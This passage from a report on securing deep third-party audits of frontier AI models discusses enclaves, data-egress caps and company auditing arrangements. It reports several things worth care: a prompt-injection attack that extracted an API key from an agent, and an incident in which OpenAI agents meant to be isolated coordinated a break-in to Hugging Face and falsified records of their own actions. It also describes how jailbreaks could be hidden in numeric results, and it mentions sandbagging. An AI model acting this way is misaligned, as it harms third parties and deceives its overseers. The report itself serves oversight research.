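The paper also reports several gaps. Gemini needs some proprietary code that the engineers couldn't easily replace with open-source parts, so AVERI couldn't inspect everything and agreed to go ahead anyway. Outsiders can't fully reproduce the operating system's fingerprint. Google's own service signed and checked the enclave's report, on Google's cloud. An auditor who distrusts Google therefore gets less protection than the design is meant to provide. These gaps matter little for the risk of attack, because Google has no reason to steal its own weights.

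Trask and colleagues say the extra computation is under 5%, citing earlier work by Nvidia. They say legal agreements and code review now slow such evaluations more than the hardware does.

Pour Demain's trial is closer to a white-box audit. It ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips in an enclave, and used UK AISI's vllm-lens software to record activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil provided the enclave, report that the enclave slowed this work by 33 to 38%. Some of the timings in their breakdown appear to come from another model, though they also give GLM-5.1's slowdown for two of the three set-ups.

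| How the model ran | Without enclave protection | With it | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| One operation at a time, no recording | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not reported |
| One operation at a time, recording activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Normally, the main processor sends the AI chip one instruction that replays a saved sequence of operations. The recording software has to run between operations, so the processor must issue them one by one. That means sending hundreds of messages per token over the encrypted link between the two chips. The AI chip's own calculations still run at almost full speed.

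The headline figure leaves out most of the delay. Recording activations in the enclave took almost five times as long as running the model normally outside it ($2.168 / 0.445 \approx 4.9$), so a test that normally takes ten hours would take about 49. About 25 of the 39 extra hours would come from running operations one at a time, which would slow the auditor even without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could avoid part of this delay by slowing down only the layers the auditor wants to see.

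These figures come from a company that sells enclaves, though they don't make its product look unusually good. The larger limitation is that GLM-5.1's weights were already public, so the trial couldn't show whether the arrangement would protect a secret model from a determined thief. It did show that white-box tools can run on a very large model in an enclave with tolerable overhead.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes combining an enclave with an interface for internal signals and controls on what information leaves. It offers three arrangements that distribute trust differently between the parties. The designers consider the enclave technology ready for use, but say that engineers still have to build and test the interface. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) was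 more cautious about the hardware, estimating that enclaves for evaluation were one to four years away. It warned that they might need new chips, because nobody knew how well existing ones would resist attack.

None of these pilots has combined an enclave, a secret model and access to the model's internals. The Gemini trial did not include access to internals, and Pour Demain's did not use a secret model. Researchers broadly agree that secure infrastructure could let outsiders examine models more deeply with limited loss of security, but companies have built much less of it than is technically possible.

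### How much a data cap can stop

An egress limit is a cap or check on the data that may leave a computing environment. It works well against theft of the weights because they are so large. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte. If only a gigabyte may leave each day, a thief needs

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{9}\ \text{bytes per day}} = 1{,}000\ \text{days}$$

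to get it all out. In an audit of 20 days, the thief could take 2% of the model.

The cap on outgoing data has to cover all the auditors together. If one intruder controlled ten accounts, each capped at a gigabyte a day, they could steal a 1,000-gigabyte model in 100 days instead of 1,000. Smaller models also need tighter caps, because an intruder with a single account could copy a 10-gigabyte safety filter in ten days.

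Internal signals use up the allowance quickly. In a model with 100 layers and a width of 16,384, storing each activation in two bytes takes

$$100 \times 16{,}384 \times 2 = 3{,}276{,}800\ \text{bytes}$$

or about 3.3 megabytes, for every token. A million tokens, which is roughly the length of ten novels, would produce 3.3 terabytes of activations, more than three times the size of the model. The table shows what could leave under a cap of a gigabyte a day.

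| Data | Size | Amount allowed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 terabyte for the whole model | 0.1% of the model |
| Activations from every layer | 3.3 megabytes per token | 305 tokens |
| Activations from one layer | 33 kilobytes per token | About 30,500 tokens |
| One score from a probe | 2 bytes per token | 500 million tokens |
| Adversarial inputs | 400 bytes each | 2.5 million inputs |

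Under a strict limit on the data auditors can take out of the company's environment, an auditor could export every activation for only about a paragraph of text a day. Auditors can still do their work if they can run their calculations, such as probes, inside the environment and export only the scores, which are too small to reach the limit.

The last row shows why a cap on outgoing data can't keep an attack from getting out. If the cap were tightened a hundredfold, to 10 megabytes a day, sending out even the small filter would take 1,000 days, but an auditor could still send out 25,000 adversarial inputs a day. Any cap that allows a written report also allows a 400-byte adversarial input.

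Hurel and colleagues recommend different safeguards for model theft and jailbreaks. They recommend enclaves and environments that allow no exports to protect against theft. For jailbreaks, they suggest isolated fine-tuning, limits on how long testers have access, and agreed procedures for disclosing what the testers find.

### Keeping an attack from getting out

A company can have someone check everything the auditor takes out. A reviewer would probably notice a string of gibberish in a report, but might miss a jailbreak written in ordinary English. Even a table of results can hide one. A result rounded to three digits can carry almost 10 bits of information, so about 320 results have room for a 400-byte message. The reviewer therefore has to check the code that produced the numbers as well as the numbers, and even that doesn't stop the auditor from remembering a short attack.

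The more reliable method is to hide the attack from the auditor. The auditor submits a program that searches for adversarial inputs and tests them inside the company's environment. The auditor receives the success rate but not the successful inputs, which go to the staff who repair the model.

This can make the difference between an audit that raises the risk and one that lowers it. Take again the invented case of a weakness that attackers have a 2% chance of finding unaided and the company has a 60% chance of fixing. A 10% chance of a leak raised the attackers' chance to 4.7%. If keeping the inputs inside cuts the chance of a leak to 1%, the attackers' chance becomes

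$$0.4 \times (0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.01) \approx 1.2\%$$

which is lower than without the audit. The benefit depends on the company receiving the inputs. If an enclave hides them from the company too, and nobody passes them on, the company can't fix anything.

Logging gives the company a record of every attack that succeeded, so it can test them all on the version it releases. If an attack later becomes public, the log also helps investigators work out who had seen it. Logging doesn't stop attacks from leaking.

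The company can also withhold gradients, which makes it harder to develop strong attacks on filters and on models that accept images. This does not hinder attacks that testers find by ordinary prompting.

### What each restriction costs the audit

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that evaluators need to examine a model's internals to uncover latent risks. The technical restrictions on access differ greatly in how much they interfere with such examination.

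A company can refuse to hand over a copy of the weights without limiting the audit much, because the auditor can run the tests on the company's servers. The audit takes longer this way, and the auditor depends on the company to keep the servers running and offer the right tools.

Withholding gradients weakens an audit of a chatbot's text responses only slightly, but it matters more when the auditor is testing a filter or a model that accepts images. A company that refuses gradients in those cases should at least run the auditor's gradient-based search itself and report the success rate.

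Without access to activations, or the ability to change them, auditors lose the best available check on whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Withholding this access adds little security, because changing activations on the company's servers doesn't produce an input that works on the public service, and an interface can limit how many activations leave those servers.

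Showing auditors only success rates makes their results harder to check. Automated judges make mistakes, and an auditor who can't read any of the answers can't spot them. Letting the auditor read a small random sample of the answers would catch most of these mistakes, though it would still expose a few of the attacks.

The main drawback of a data cap is that it limits later analysis. An auditor who leaves with only a probe's scores can't apply a better probe to the same activations next year. The company could keep the activations on its own servers for future audits, since a few terabytes of storage is cheap, but it would have to protect them for as long as it kept them.

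Requiring approval for every analysis may do the most damage to an audit. In UK AISI's sandbagging game, the auditors ran out of time before they tried the one fine-tuning run that would have exposed the second sandbagger, and waiting for approvals would make such misses more common. The company would also learn from each request what the auditor suspects, and could refuse it. Beers and Toner point out that every company in OpenMined's trials could turn down any question it didn't like. They suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research that they would prefer to decline.

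## How do companies and regulators handle the risk today?

Anthropic and OpenAI now bring in small teams of auditors, have them work on company computers and review what the auditors publish. The auditors learn a lot about how the companies train and monitor their models, but only one of the arrangements clearly involves looking inside a model. When companies have explained their redactions, they have mostly cited concerns about competitors rather than attackers.

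### Offices, laptops and background checks

Anthropic has given METR's team company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar offer from OpenAI to Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. This arrangement keeps the company's files off the auditor's systems and lets the company log what each auditor opens and close the account on the last day.

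OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team in advance and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Screening makes it less likely that a company gives a thief access, but it could also let a company turn away an auditor it finds inconvenient. To protect its independence, Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

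Auditors also take precautions. METR (2026) checks the backgrounds and references of new staff and trains them one-to-one, with mock questioning about sensitive subjects. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives every unreleased model an animal codename. Only the researchers evaluating a model can query it or read its answers, an example of least privilege, the rule that people should have only the access their task requires. Staff can reach most services only from approved devices. METR monitors its logs for signs of a stolen account and periodically reviews who has access to what.

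Some of the leaks METR worries about are ordinary, such as a meeting's name appearing on the display outside a conference room, or an employee betting on a public prediction market about something they know from work. Even confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model can reveal information, because refusing to answer the same question about another model would then suggest that METR has access to that one.

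### Two near-misses at METR

Two attacks on METR's systems earlier in 2026 tested these precautions, and METR believes that neither exposed sensitive information (METR, 2026).

In March, attackers stole a key that let METR use an AI company's public models. A researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the AI-written app had silently switched off its login check. The attackers prompted one of the agents to reveal the key. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of computing, which the company had been giving METR for free.

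METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use huge amounts of computing power and produce odd errors. Auditors in general are hard to monitor because their normal work includes heavy use and suspicious requests. An alarm designed for ordinary customers will either go off constantly or have to be switched off.

Least privilege limited the damage. The researcher had no access to sensitive models or data, so neither did the attackers.

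METR has since shortened the life of its login credentials. If the attackers spent the $600,000 evenly, they used about $29,000 a day, so a key that expired after 24 hours could have reduced the loss to roughly that amount. But the attackers had given themselves lasting access to the server, so if it had automatically collected a new key each day, they could have taken each new key.

The second incident came closer to exposing secrets. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to leading models systematically probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed a database. The database should have held only results from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had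 discovered the bug.

METR took most of its public services offline while it investigated, and later separated them from its internal systems. It has also hired a security lead.

The incidents show that criminals target auditors, though neither attack depended on white-box access. METR says it handles sensitive material including model outputs, trade secrets and keys to models without their usual safeguards, but it doesn't mention weights. Those keys would be very useful to a criminal, so an auditor with black-box access needs good security too.

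### What Anthropic and OpenAI let auditors see

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes reports that they can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot that OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

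OpenAI has agreed on a separate scope with each of its four assessors. Mowshowitz quotes the terms for several of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives more detail on Apollo's terms.

| Auditor | Team and time | Subject and access | Weights, activations or gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risk assessment, using internal tools | Not stated |
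| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine training or oversight; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Not stated |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Model internals", which presumably include activations; weights and gradients not stated |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; answers from checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Not stated |
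| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; a handful of models with their raw reasoning | Not stated |

Auditors can have access to a checkpoint without having access to its weights. METR's terms with OpenAI refer to "sampling" checkpoints, which means sending prompts and reading the answers.

Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is the only one that clearly includes a model's internals. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

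The clearest example of white-box access is therefore the one least like an independent audit. The public terms for the other auditors mostly describe access to records, documents and conversations with staff, though these auditors may have been promised more. This material carries a different risk from gradients. A list of failures that monitoring missed could help an attacker, while details of the training data would mainly help a competitor.

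### Who decides what the public learns

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

Under its terms for Apollo Research, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learned by talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo Research can say so.

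OpenAI can also ask to delay publication. Of these powers, delay is best suited to reducing the risk of attack, because it gives the company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. A permanent redaction makes more sense for something the company can't fix, or for a trade secret.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The risk of attack is a weak reason for this rule, because outsiders can't send prompts to those models. A jailbreak might transfer to a related public model, but a general finding, such as how often the internal model deceives its testers, would be of little use to an attacker. These are also the models that the public can learn least about from other sources.

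The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company, will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee. Transluce also plans to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, so readers will know where its access was limited.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

The first major report from an arrangement of this kind came out on November 5, 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research.

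In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor with this much access can evidently still disagree with the company in public.

However, readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

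The chair of a UK parliamentary committee, Liam Byrne, then asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the removed information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic would not give the committee the omitted information or an unredacted report. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

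In the most prominent case so far, neither explanation for why the company hid an audit's evidence mentions jailbreaks or theft of the model.

Two things limit how far this case generalises. METR was studying the pace of research, so its best evidence was about research methods rather than weaknesses in a filter. An audit of Anthropic's safeguards might lead to redactions for different reasons. Anthropic also has both a commercial and a safety motive for not speeding up its rivals, since its chief executive has called on companies to "pace the frontier". Either motive would lead Anthropic to remove the same passages, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered.

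Companies could make redactions easier to judge by labelling each one with its reason. Readers could then see, for example, that 40 redactions protected trade secrets and two concealed unfixed weaknesses. The labels would reveal very little of the redacted information.

### Three researchers and seven questions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The inquiry that followed shows what auditors can do with narrow access. Two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit, investigated on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

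They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models were involved?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did their reasoning develop?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the hacking test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs would work. It also covered only the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data the investigators reviewed came from July 7 or later. The agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13, so it was out of scope.

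The investigators still learned that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to share messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts.

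The investigators couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This restriction had a plausible security purpose and applied to everyone, which makes it easier to defend than a rule only for outsiders. But it meant the investigators couldn't check whether the model would do the same thing again in slightly different circumstances.

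The investigators also depended on OpenAI for data, because they couldn't search its systems themselves, though they could ask for more material. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. To test whether the new set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

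METR says both return visits substantially deepened its understanding. The original plan was for a single two-day visit. If OpenAI had kept to it, the investigators would have published a thinner report based on material OpenAI had selected, with no good way of knowing what OpenAI had left out.

More data also created a problem, because three people couldn't read more than a thousand extremely long transcripts in six days. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI, but found them often unreliable. Unlike access to the model's internals, more people and more time would have solved this problem.

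To protect intellectual property, OpenAI redacted some numerical details and allowed the public report to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. The private version had more than 100, and the public report paraphrased some of the omitted passages. The investigators said the report noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

They were working by invitation and knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from allowing outside inquiries in future. They said this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. An auditor that a company can't exclude would have less reason to worry about this.

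According to The Decoder, METR says investigators conducting a thorough inquiry should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. In the Hugging Face case, investigators got most of the transcripts and spoke at some length with nine researchers, but couldn't run the main model or study how training had shaped it. None of the four kinds of access METR lists requires giving investigators a copy of the weights.

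### What governments can require

Much of auditors' access today depends on companies' promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pilot plausibly meets that pledge but falls short of Altman's own, more demanding one. Working with auditors can mean anything from a few weeks of supervised queries to a permanent team inside the company.

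The European Union has gone further with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it calls for independent outside evaluations as well as internal ones, with exceptions such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Companies still have a lot of room to decide how much access is adequate to give evaluators.

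Byrne's committee asked for the full report but could read only METR's conclusions, not the evidence behind them. One compromise would be to let a few cleared officials read the full report on the company's premises, as auditors do. That would protect trade secrets almost as well as a refusal does, and it would let someone outside the company and its chosen auditor check the reasoning.

By December 15, 2026, Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

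### How much access is enough?

Apollo Research argues for giving auditors employee-level access. It points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose long before a test of the finished model could have caught it. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its models, including whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. White-box access to a model doesn't help an auditor assess those procedures.

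The Frontier Model Forum's advice to give assessors only the information they need can be reconciled with Apollo Research's view, depending on which employees the auditor is compared with. Most employees don't need to see the weights, and a company that follows least privilege won't let them. An auditor could have the same access as the internal team doing the same job, which is roughly what Anthropic says it has given METR. This would satisfy both principles, provided that the company gives its own safety team enough access.

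Auditors can also examine unreleased models without embedding in a company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal model, including its raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details could appear in the public one. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than tied to a product launch. An auditor has less chance to notice something unexpected this way than during months inside the company, but there are fewer long-lived accounts to protect.

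In work from the institute AVERI, Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that would make such differences explicit. The levels run from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. A six-week pilot and a permanent team would no longer both be described simply as "independent evaluation". The levels also give companies a reason to accept more intrusive audits, because those audits would support stronger claims about safety.

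Access doesn't guarantee good evidence, however. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face points out that evaluators also need the right expertise, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. An AI agent's abilities also depend on the software around the model, so someone who studies only the model, however deeply, may misjudge the product. Solaiman adds that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. For a closed model, a second auditor could repeat the test on the company's own machines without receiving a copy of the weights.
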